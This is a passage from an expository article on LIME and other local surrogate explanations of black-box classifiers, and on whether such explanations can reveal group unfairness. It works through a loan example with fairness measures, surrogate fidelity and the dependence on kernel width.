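# Local surrogate explanations of black-box classifiers and their use to explain group fairness

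## Black-box classifiers, surrogate models and group fairness

A local surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain one decision of a complex machine-learning model. The simple model imitates the complex one on cases close to the one being explained. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes it as still widely adopted. A doctor or a loan officer can use LIME to ask why the model gave a particular answer for a patient or an applicant. Researchers have also tried to use such explanations to find out why a model treats whole groups of people differently, for example by approving fewer women than men. These differences are the subject of group fairness, a field that developed largely apart from the study of explanations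 and has its own vocabulary.

### Classifiers and black boxes

A classifier is a function that takes in a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of answers. The items in the description are its features: for a loan application, perhaps income, existing debt and years in the current job. Many classifiers first compute a score, a single number that rises with the predicted chance of a good outcome, and then turn the score into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write R for the score and Ŷ for the decision, so that

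Ŷ = 1 if R > t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise,

where t is the cut-off and 1 is the favourable answer, here a loan. The hat matters. Ŷ is the prediction, while plain Y is the true label: whether the applicant in fact repays. A lender learns Y months or years after the decision, and for the applicants it turned away it usually never learns Y at all.

Treating a classifier as a black box means submitting inputs and reading the outputs without looking inside. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, where the analyst can examine all the internal mechanics, and with a middle case where the analyst can access the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each input changes). Outsiders often have no alternative to the black box, because companies keep their models private. Even a developer who can inspect every parameter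 of a large neural network may be little better off, because none of those parameters amounts to a reason for a refusal. From here on, f is the black box and f(x) is its output on the case x.

### Surrogates, global and local

A surrogate is a simpler model g fitted to the outputs f(x), not to Y. Its purpose is to copy f, including f's mistakes, so if a bank's classifier wrongly refused everybody called Smith, a good surrogate would refuse them too. Fidelity is the degree to which g matches f on a stated set of cases, while accuracy is the degree to which a model matches the truth. A surrogate can score much higher on one than on the other.

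A global surrogate imitates f on every input. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* grew small decision trees by querying trained neural networks. The trees' fidelity, the share of test cases on which they agreed with their networks, ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four data sets. On the heart-disease data, the trees had 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy.

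A local surrogate imitates f only near one chosen input x. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) groups local and global surrogates together under surrogate fitting, and the two are mathematically similar. Fitting a global surrogate means finding the model g that disagrees least with f over the whole population. A local surrogate is fitted the same way, but with most of the weight on cases near x. LIME also penalises a g that is too complicated to read.

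Global and local surrogates can explain the same classifier differently. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below 20,000 and, above that line, decides on debt alone. A global surrogate has to include both income and debt. A local surrogate fitted around a heavily indebted applicant who earns 60,000 will correctly give all the weight to debt and none to income, since no modest change in that applicant's income would alter the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that fidelity near x does not imply fidelity everywhere, because a feature that matters overall may not matter near x, and vice versa. They settled for local fidelity because a global explanation that is both faithful and readable is hard to find for a complex model. This restriction matters little for a single applicant, but it matters more for a group, because some of its members are far from one another.

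### Protected attributes, proxies and three measures

A protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. A proxy is another feature that is correlated with the protected attribute. Fragkathoulas and colleagues give zip code as a proxy for race and keywords in a résumé as a proxy for gender.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data may not remove a difference between groups, because other features can act as proxies for it. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Adult, a data set drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier gave the favourable prediction to men more often than to women, by 16.5 percentage points. When they retrained it without the sex column, the difference was still 15.2 points. A model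 trained without that column can produce such a difference only through features that are distributed differently among men and women, and marital status is an obvious candidate in this data set. The same deletion had a larger effect on 2023 census data from Louisiana, where it cut the difference from 25.6 points to 12.9.

The quantity in these comparisons is the positive-rate gap. Let S stand for a person's group, with two groups A and B, and read P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) as the share of group A that gets the favourable decision. Then

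positive-rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).

Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. Hardt and colleagues object to it as a definition of fairness for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, one that lends to exactly those who will repay.

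Their own proposals bring in the true label. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).

The quantity on each side is the true positive rate. Equalized odds requires this and also an equal false positive rate, the share of those who would default who nevertheless get the loan:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

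A perfect predictor always satisfies both. On the Adult data, with sex included, Papanikou and colleagues found that the true positive rates for men and women differed by 9.3 points and the false positive rates by 8.4 points, so the classifier failed all three tests.

There are other definitions of group fairness, but as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) recall in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (roughly, that a given score means the same chance of repayment in every group) cannot all hold when the groups' true repayment rates differ.

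Of the three measures defined here, only the positive-rate gap does not require true labels. Anyone who can query the black box and knows which applicants belong to which group can compute it immediately. Computing equal opportunity or equalized odds requires waiting to see who repays. This difference matters more than usual for surrogates, because a method like LIME queries f on artificial applicants, which have no true labels.

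### Fair outcomes and fair process

All three measures depend only on how group, decision and true label occur together in the population. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they do not depend on which features the classifier uses or how it uses them. They also prove that two situations can match in all these statistics even though their variables depend on one another in different ways. An oblivious test cannot distinguish two such situations, even when the difference would lead most people to judge one fair and the other unfair.

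Fairness in this sense is outcome fairness, often called distributive fairness. The alternative is process fairness, or procedural fairness, which concerns the features a model relies on. In 2016, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed an early definition in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, measuring process fairness as the share of people who consider all of the classifier's features fair to use. They asked 100 American online workers about nine features that a court might use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Using the number of prior offences was acceptable to 95% of them, and using race to 21%. Support for using race rose to 42% when respondents were asked to suppose that it made the predictions more accurate, and fell to 17% when they were asked to suppose that it made black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk.

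A respondent counts as approving of a classifier only if they accept every feature it uses, so a classifier's approval rate can be no higher than that of its least accepted feature. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine features. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of respondents accepted all of its features. A classifier that used only prior offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% of respondents accepted that feature.

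That definition needs a list of features and a poll, but it leaves out how heavily the classifier relies on each feature and whether it does so equally for everyone. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) therefore measures process fairness between groups with feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to an output. The coefficients of a local linear surrogate are feature attributions, so LIME is a candidate for computing them.

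Popoola and Sheppard think a classifier can pass outcome tests of fairness and still be unfair in how it reaches its decisions. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the explanation for one shows a heavy penalty for debt, while the explanation for the other shows a large reward for income. Demographic parity does not detect this difference, since both applicants were approved. The example relies on the strong assumption that the two explanations describe the model correctly.

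In the experiments in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), training a model for a fair decision process also improved its outcomes. Training for equal outcomes shifted the decision process towards favouring the disadvantaged group, which offset the bias towards the advantaged group in the data.

### The example lender

The example from here on is a lender whose classifier is simple enough to check by hand. It is based on *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021), which describes a black box with a cut-off of 5 for the majority and 6 for a minority that makes up 27% of the population. The example keeps those numbers and adds a distribution of scores.

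Applicants belong to group A (73% of them) or group B (27%). In both groups the scores run evenly from 0 to 10, so that a tenth of each group falls between any two neighbouring whole numbers. The lender approves members of A who score above 5 and members of B who score above 6. The approval rates follow at once:

- group A: (10 − 5) / 10 = 50%
- group B: (10 − 6) / 10 = 40%

The positive-rate gap is 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 applicants, the lender approves 365 of the 730 in A (50%) and 108 of the 270 in B (40%). If the lender had applied A's cut-off to B, it would have approved 135 of them. The gap is therefore entirely due to the 27 members of B with scores between 5 and 6. Some tests use the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference. Hardt and colleagues mention one with a threshold of 0.8, after the "80% rule" of the legal literature, which is exactly the example lender's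 ratio of 40/50.

We can't tell yet whether it satisfies equal opportunity, because that depends on who would repay. Suppose first that in both groups everyone with a score above 5 would repay and nobody else would. The lender then approves all the good borrowers in A but only four fifths of those in B, so equal opportunity fails by 20 percentage points. Suppose instead that the cutoff for repaying is 6 in B and still 5 in A. The lender then approves every good borrower and no bad one in either group, so equalized odds holds exactly. The lender's decisions are the same in both cases, and so is the positive-rate gap of 10 percentage points.

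So the separate cut-offs do not by themselves show that the lender is unfair. They might even be a remedy for unfairness. Dai and colleagues suggest that a fairness intervention during training could have produced such a pattern, and Hardt and colleagues use different cut-offs for different groups to make a classifier satisfy equalized odds. The gap does not reveal the cut-offs either. A lender with a single cut-off of 5 would show the same 50% and 40% if the scores in B ran evenly from 0 to about 8.3 instead of 10. The gap would then come from the scores, not from the rule as it does for the example lender.

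Someone with the full list of decisions and groups can calculate the size of the gap by subtraction, without an explanation method. But Dai and colleagues point out that people who receive explanations often lack the information for this calculation and might hope to learn about the model's fairness from the explanations. Even for those who have the list, the calculation doesn't show why the gap exists.

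If the lender refuses a member of B with a score of 5.5, a local surrogate fitted around her application may show what counted against her. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain individual decisions like this one. The 10 points are a difference between two averages taken over everyone who applied, not a fact about any one applicant. Can a method built to explain one refusal also explain that difference?

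## An explanation as a simple function chosen from an interpretable class

The refused member of group B wants to know why, and in LIME that question has a narrow technical meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as a function g, taken from a class G of models that a person can read. Linear models and decision trees are typical choices for G. The explanation of what f does with the case x is the member of G that solves

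ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ],

where "argmin" stands for the g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible.

### The terms of the definition

L measures how badly g imitates f near x. The proximity kernel π_x settles what "near" means: it gives each sampled case z a weight between 0 and 1, high if z resembles x and low if it does not. For linear models Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared errors,

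L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

with one term for each sampled case. If g misses f by 0.2 on a close neighbour of x with weight 1, the miss adds 0.04 to the loss. The same miss on a remote case with weight 0.1 adds only 0.004.

The functions f and g take different descriptions of the same case, and the prime on z′ marks the one that g takes. f takes the raw input, which for an image classifier means three colour values for every pixel. g takes the interpretable representation, a string of ones and zeros with one digit for each component a person would recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image. A one means the component is present. For a text or an image, x itself has a one in every position, and every sample is x with some parts missing.

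The interpretable representation makes g readable, but it also limits what g can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches from a photograph does not change its tone, so no combination of patches can explain the label. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) object that a g that takes ones and zeros cannot, strictly speaking, approximate an f that takes continuous numbers. Their own definition gives f and g the same inputs and requires the method to return f itself if f already belongs to G and the samples cover everything f can receive. Eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, fit their general scheme and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

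Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It is needed because G restricts only the kind of model, and a model of a readable kind can still be too large to read, such as a linear model with 5,000 nonzero coefficients. Ω measures the size of a linear model by its number of nonzero coefficients and the size of a tree by its depth. Keeping Ω separate from G also lets an analyst set different limits for different readers without changing the kind of model.

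*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) discusses how complexity can enter such a problem either as a penalty traded against fidelity or as a hard constraint. LIME writes a hard constraint as a penalty Ω, which is zero if g has at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite if it has more, so g cannot exceed K however much fidelity would improve. Poyiadzi and colleagues also find that the trade-off between fidelity and complexity improves as the surrogate covers a smaller region.

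*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) restates the idea for interpretability research in general. It uses a distribution of questions about a system, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of how far an explanation's answers are from the system's. In LIME, the sampling and the kernel define the distribution, G is the set of explanations and the squared error is the measure. The paper also warns that explanations may not be identifiable, since several incompatible ones may match the system equally well on the chosen questions. An example with only two components appears below.

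### From the formula to an algorithm

Computing L exactly would require f's output on every possible case near x. LIME estimates it from a sample instead:

1. Switch off a random selection of the components of x′ to get a perturbed version z′. The number that stay on is random too, so some samples are nearly identical to x and others retain very little of it.
2. Translate each z′ back into a raw input z, and query f for its output f(z).
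3. Weight each sample by π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Select K components with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, components enter the model, and LIME takes K of them.
5. Throw away Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk, and refit the K chosen components by weighted least squares. The new coefficients are the local weights, which LIME presents as the explanation.

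Using Lasso saves time. Finding the best 10 words in a text of 100 different words by brute force would mean comparing more than 17 trillion subsets. With the shortcut, which Ribeiro and colleagues call K-Lasso, a laptop in 2016 could explain one prediction in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples. The classifier was a random forest, which pooled the votes of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes, because each query to the network took longer.

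Steps 1 and 2 depend on the kind of data. In a text, each component is a distinct word, which LIME switches off by deleting it. In an image, each component is a super-pixel, a connected patch of similar pixels, which LIME switches off by greying it out. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the Inception network a picture containing an acoustic guitar, and it assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar" and 0.24 to "acoustic guitar". The patches that counted most towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

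Tabular data is harder to handle because a person's income can't be deleted. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) explains that LIME instead divides each numerical feature into brackets. A component then means "keeps this person's bracket" or, for a feature such as marital status, "keeps this person's value". In the paper's example, one feature has the brackets below 2, 2 to 7, and above 7, and another has the brackets below 0, and 0 or more. A case with the values 4 and 2 falls into the middle bracket of the first feature and the upper bracket of the second, and only these two brackets become components. A sampled case scores one on a component if it falls into the same bracket as x, and zero otherwise.

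A local weight on "income between 30,000 and 45,000" therefore compares that bracket with all the others, both richer and poorer. If f approves the rich and refuses the poor, the two comparisons can cancel, leaving a weight near zero on a feature that f relies on heavily.

Brackets also complicate the conversion back to raw values in step 2, since "between 30,000 and 45,000" does not specify a single salary. LIME draws a salary at random from a normal distribution fitted to the bracket and truncated at its edges. Sokol and colleagues trace some of the instability of LIME's explanations to this draw. If a lender's cut-off is 40,000, the draw may also put two samples with identical ones and zeros on opposite sides of it. The samples then get opposite decisions, and g cannot reproduce both because it is a function of the ones and zeros alone. For tabular data, Sokol and colleagues suggest sampling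 raw values first and then sorting them into brackets. This avoids the conversion, but it needs a sampler that stays close to x.

### A lender with two conditions

Take a new lender, simpler than the example lender, that approves an application only if income is high AND there is no past default. An approved applicant asks for an explanation. Her two components are "keeps high income" and "keeps clean record". With only four combinations to try, there is no need for random sampling or Lasso. The surrogate is

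g(z′) = w₀ + w₁ · (keeps high income) + w₂ · (keeps clean record).

(Ribeiro and colleagues write g without the constant w₀. The example includes one, as ordinary regression does.)

| High income | Clean record | Lender's decision f | g with equal weights | Proximity weight | g with proximity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.93 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
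| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.67 |

Suppose first that all four combinations count equally. High income changes the decision from 0 to 1 when the record is clean and makes no difference when it is not. Least squares averages these two effects, so w₁ = 0.5. The clean record gets the same weight, and the constant is −0.25.

Now let the nearer combinations count for more, with the proximity weights in the table. The two components play identical roles, so they share a single local weight w, and minimising the loss comes down to two equations:

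2.1 w₀ + 3w = 1
3w₀ + 5w = 2

The solution is w = 0.8 and w₀ = −0.67. For the applicant herself, g gives −0.67 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.93, while f gives 1.

The local weight of 0.8 is a compromise between two effects, not a number in the lender's rule. For this applicant, losing either component would turn approval into refusal, an effect of 1. For somebody with neither component, gaining one would change nothing, an effect of 0. The kernel determines where the local weight falls between them. If the last row of the table had a kernel weight of zero, both local weights would be exactly 1 and g would match f on the other three rows.

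The local weights can also fail to show the form of the rule. Imagine another lender that approves anyone with a high income OR a clean record. With equal weights, its two local weights are again 0.5 each, and only the constant differs, at −0.25 for the strict lender and 0.25 for the lenient one. LIME usually presents an explanation as a bar chart of the local weights, which would be identical for the two lenders. Using proximity weights does separate them, giving local weights of 0.8 for AND and 0.2 for OR, but a reader would have to know a good deal about LIME to infer the rule from either pair of numbers.

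The identifiability problem is easy to see when K = 1. One possible surrogate for the AND lender uses only income, with a local weight of 0.67, and another uses only the clean record, with the same weight and the same loss. With random sampling, chance would determine which one is chosen, so two applicants with the same details could be given different explanations, one that she got the loan for her income and the other that she got it for her record.

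Choosing decision trees as G removes all these difficulties. A two-level tree can represent "high income and clean record" exactly, with no constant to interpret. Sokol and colleagues recommend tree surrogates for a similar reason. On a standard artificial data set shaped like two interlocking crescents, their linear surrogate misclassified part of one crescent, while a small tree followed the boundary closely and expressed it as readable conditions. Neither choice of G is right in general, because the better one depends on whether the explanation should state conditions, as a tree does, or rank influences, as a linear model does.

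### The tests of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that are small by present standards, including some simple enough that the researchers knew which words they used. In one test, they trained decision trees and logistic regressions (a standard, nearly linear kind of classifier) to tell positive from negative reviews. They used two data sets, one of book reviews and one of DVD reviews, each with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. They limited every classifier to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words it had used, then used LIME to produce a ten-word explanation of each test prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words used, for both kinds of classifier on both data sets. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because a single change often does not affect a tree's prediction.

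This was a favourable setting because, for the logistic regressions, the correct answer lay almost inside G. The score also didn't depend on whether the local weights were the right size, or on whether unused words padded out the list of ten. Mathematical guarantees have a similar restriction. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME provably recovers the coefficients of f when f is linear, which is when an explanation is least necessary.

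Other tests examined whether explanations help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On 1,638 web pages, split evenly between the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The held-out messages had the same headers as the training messages, so the usual accuracy test could not have revealed the fault.

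They then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to repair the classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten-word explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted the marked words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more people worked on each of these, giving 50, and another round gave 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. The researchers tested two ways for a program to pick the messages to show. With the better one, a chain of three workers deleted about 200 words. At least half of the workers had marked 174 of those words, so they largely agreed about what was irrelevant. No comparison group worked without explanations, so some of the gain might have come from any display of the vocabulary.

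In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

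The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and the students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so some may have noticed the snow only on a second look. But a second look probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 12 to 25. The more serious limitation for fairness is that these faults were easy to recognize. Snow and header words are visible components that anyone can tell are irrelevant. A zip code that acts as a proxy for race looks like an ordinary fact about an applicant, so an explanation that lists it might not alarm anybody.

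### Causes, justifications and replacement models

LIME looks for causes in one sense, because changing an input to f and recording the new output is an experiment on f. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, treats the result as information about causal patterns in the black box's behaviour. This information concerns what caused the refusal, not whether heavy debt causes people to default, since f may rely on debt merely because debt and default occurred together in the training data.

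A local weight can mislead even about what would change the refusal. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises her income and also resets her years in the current job to zero. LIME's samples switch components on and off without following such links. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish the effect of intervening on a feature in the world from what most attribution methods compute, which is an association relative to a chosen set of reference cases. In LIME, the perturbed samples are the reference cases. Interpreting the association as a causal effect requires assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers seldom state them.

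A justification gives the moral reasons for treating someone in a certain way. Fleisher calls it a normative explanation and argues that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of a decision are owed one. It must state the reasons that actually drove the decision, and the person must be able to understand them. A faithful surrogate can help meet both requirements, but it cannot make the reasons good ones. If LIME correctly shows that a bank refused an applicant because of her race, the bank has an explanation for the refusal but no justification.

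An interpretable model can also replace f instead of explaining it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a formula for fitting short rule lists that closely resembles LIME's. It minimises the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, plus λ times the model's size. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin's formula measures error against the true labels over all the data, whereas LIME's measures it against f near x.

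One such rule list predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors and is used in American courts. A court that used the rule list would not need a surrogate, because the list itself is a complete explanation of its predictions.

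A surrogate that copies f well may still be unfit to replace it. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate of a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs scored 0.9186 for agreement with the network but predicted actual costs less accurately than the network did.

### Must an approximation be wrong?

Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats, starts from the point that if g matched f perfectly, g would equal f, and the bank could discard f and use g. So any surrogate of a model that needs one must be wrong somewhere. Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with f 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, or f either.

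Han and colleagues prove a version of the first step. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any member of G achieves in approximating f. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. If f belongs to G, d is zero and the bound is trivial.

But it matters where the errors fall. For the bank that decides on debt once income passes 20,000, the explanation "debt alone" is exact for a well-paid applicant and everyone near her. It fails only for people on low incomes, and nobody would use it to explain their refusals. The analyst can also easily check whether g and f agree on a particular case by querying f. Ribeiro and colleagues propose giving the user an estimate of fidelity along with the explanation. The 90% argument is strongest against a single global surrogate applied to everybody.

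Rudin's other point is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the surrogate and the black box agreed on every input. Two models can give the same outputs and use different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, and both features are correlated with race in the data sets Rudin has worked with. A surrogate could therefore copy such a model accurately with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin would rename such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

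How far this affects LIME depends on its samples. A model fitted to the records of real people, like ProPublica's, reflects the correlations among their features. LIME generates its own samples. If these vary race independently of age and criminal history, and f ignores race, then race should get a local weight close to zero. Such samples protect LIME from ProPublica's alleged mistake because they leave out correlations that can mislead a surrogate about what f computes. But those same correlations let a classifier without a race column treat racial groups differently.

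Fleisher responds to the general objection that surrogates offer rationalisations instead of explanations. He accepts that a LIME model computes something different from f and is not perfectly faithful to it, but he argues that this doesn't mean it gives little understanding, since scientific models have the same two defects. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores interactions between gas molecules. At low pressure these interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure and volume, and leaving them out makes that relation easier to see. Similarly, LIME sets the weights of minor features to zero so that the reader can concentrate on the features that made the difference.

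Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood itself is not the problem, but thinks the comparison is not yet justified for LIME. A good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference. One test is to remove from the input every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether f still gives the same decision. For the AND lender, the surrogate with K = 1 that mentions only income fails this test, because removing the clean record turns the approval into a refusal. The surrogate with both components passes. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has applied this test to LIME. Physicists also know when the ideal gas law breaks down, whereas a loan applicant given a bar chart does not know when a linear surrogate breaks down.

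Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that interpretable models are approximations too. They simplify the world as a surrogate simplifies f, so anyone who accepts interpretable models has little reason to reject surrogates. The parallel fails for an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her. If the bank decides by a short rule list, the list gives the exact reason for the refusal, even though it may be wrong about who will repay. A surrogate can also be wrong about the reason. Oh's defence is more convincing in its intended setting, scientific research, where researchers can test the hypotheses that explanations suggest. In the main example, explanations of a model trained on pancreatic tissue led researchers to measure how close clusters of hormone-producing cells lay to fat cells, and they found that the clusters were significantly closer in patients with type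 2 diabetes.

Günther and colleagues have since raised a different objection, which applies even if the explanation is correct. They ask how much one can learn about f from an explanation. Given the output of f on x, f could be any of a set of functions, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. It is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, where complexity is roughly the capacity to fit random labels. They prove that the gradient of f at x is uninformative in this sense if f is known only to be differentiable, because f could still have almost any values a short distance from x. The gradient becomes informative if f is known to be smooth enough, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around x.

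They class LIME with the gradient methods, as an approximation to the gradient, but the proof concerns the gradient itself. LIME's local weights summarise f's outputs on thousands of cases spread around x, not just the slope at x, so the result does not automatically apply to LIME. The result still weakens the reply that local errors are harmless. That reply worked for the bank with the 20,000 threshold because we knew its rule was simple near the applicant, which we don't know for a real black box.

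Rudin's solution is to stop using black boxes for serious decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well, and Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. The claim is most plausible for tables of meaningful features, which are what lenders and courts mostly have. Fleisher notes that many developers still see a clear advantage in using neural networks for tasks such as vision and translation, and Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that a linear model with five or ten features could handle text. But Rudin's advice is for whoever chooses the model. A refused applicant, or an auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination, needs to know what the lender's existing model f did, and they could not learn that from a better model the lender could have used.

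## What counts as local and what counts as faithful

If the example lender fits a local surrogate around the refused member of group B, whose score is 5.5, the explanation she gets depends on how the lender's analyst sets up the method. Sokol and colleagues divide the set-up into three modules that an analyst can change separately: the interpretable representation, which for a table includes the brackets; the sampling of artificial cases; and the generation of the explanation, which includes the proximity kernel and the interpretable class G. LIME is one of many possible combinations of these modules. The claim "g is faithful to f near x" has no definite meaning until the analyst has fixed all three, because they determine which points are near, how much each one counts and what form g may take.

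### One refusal at four widths

Take a g that is linear in the score and in membership of group A. To fit it, sample scores evenly within some window, assign each artificial applicant to A or B with equal probability, and count them all equally. (The proximity kernel is then 1 inside the window and 0 outside it.) With unlimited samples, least squares gives these local weights:

| Scores sampled | Local weight of being in group A | Local weight of one more point of score | R² |
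|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 to 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 to 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

For scores between 5 and 6, the lender approves every member of A and refuses every member of B, so the narrowest surrogate attributes the refusal entirely to her group. Over the full range, group changes the decision for only a tenth of the scores, and a one-point change in score counts for more than group does. A lawyer suing the lender would choose the first row and the lender's lawyer would choose the last, though both rows are calculated correctly.

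R² is a common measure of fidelity. It equals 1 when g matches f exactly on the chosen points, 0 when g does no better than always predicting f's average over them, and less than 0 when g does worse. In the table, R² partly measures how easy f is to imitate in each window, so values from different neighbourhoods are not comparable. R² can also be undefined. For example, a window of one point either way around a member of B with a score of 8 contains only approvals, so both local weights are zero and computing R² means dividing zero by zero.

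There is no accepted rule for choosing the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a narrow kernel where f is highly non-linear, but adds that it is difficult, if not impossible, to pick a reasonable width when the shape of f is unknown. People who need an explanation usually do not know the shape of f.

### What the weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's local weights converge to on tabular data as the number of samples grows. They assumed that f is linear, with slope a_j in feature j, that the samples follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every feature, and that there is no penalty Ω. They kept LIME's brackets. The local weight of feature j then tends to

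β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j)),

where α_j is the share of the kernel-weighted samples that fall in x's bracket, and θ_j depends on how far the bracket's two edges lie from the centre of those samples. A little algebra turns this into something easier to read:

β_j = a_j × (average of feature j inside x's bracket − average outside it),

with both averages taken over the kernel-weighted samples.

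For a linear f, the slopes a_j are its gradient, so the local weights track the gradient. A feature that f ignores has a slope of zero and gets a weight near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features and 10,000 samples. The first two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were about zero. LIME found the right features and signs, but one weight was nearly three times the size of the other, although the slopes were equally steep. The difference comes from the second factor, the contrast between inside and outside the bracket. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against reading much into the size of a weight.

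That second factor can also be zero or negative. Suppose f is a credit score that rises by one point for every extra 1,000 of income. The sampled incomes average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, LIME uses quartiles as brackets, and the applicant earns 45,000, which puts her in the bracket from 40,000 to about 46,700. The formula gives:

- kernel width 5,000: local weight −1.1
- kernel width 6,900: local weight 0
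- kernel width 10,000: local weight +1.3

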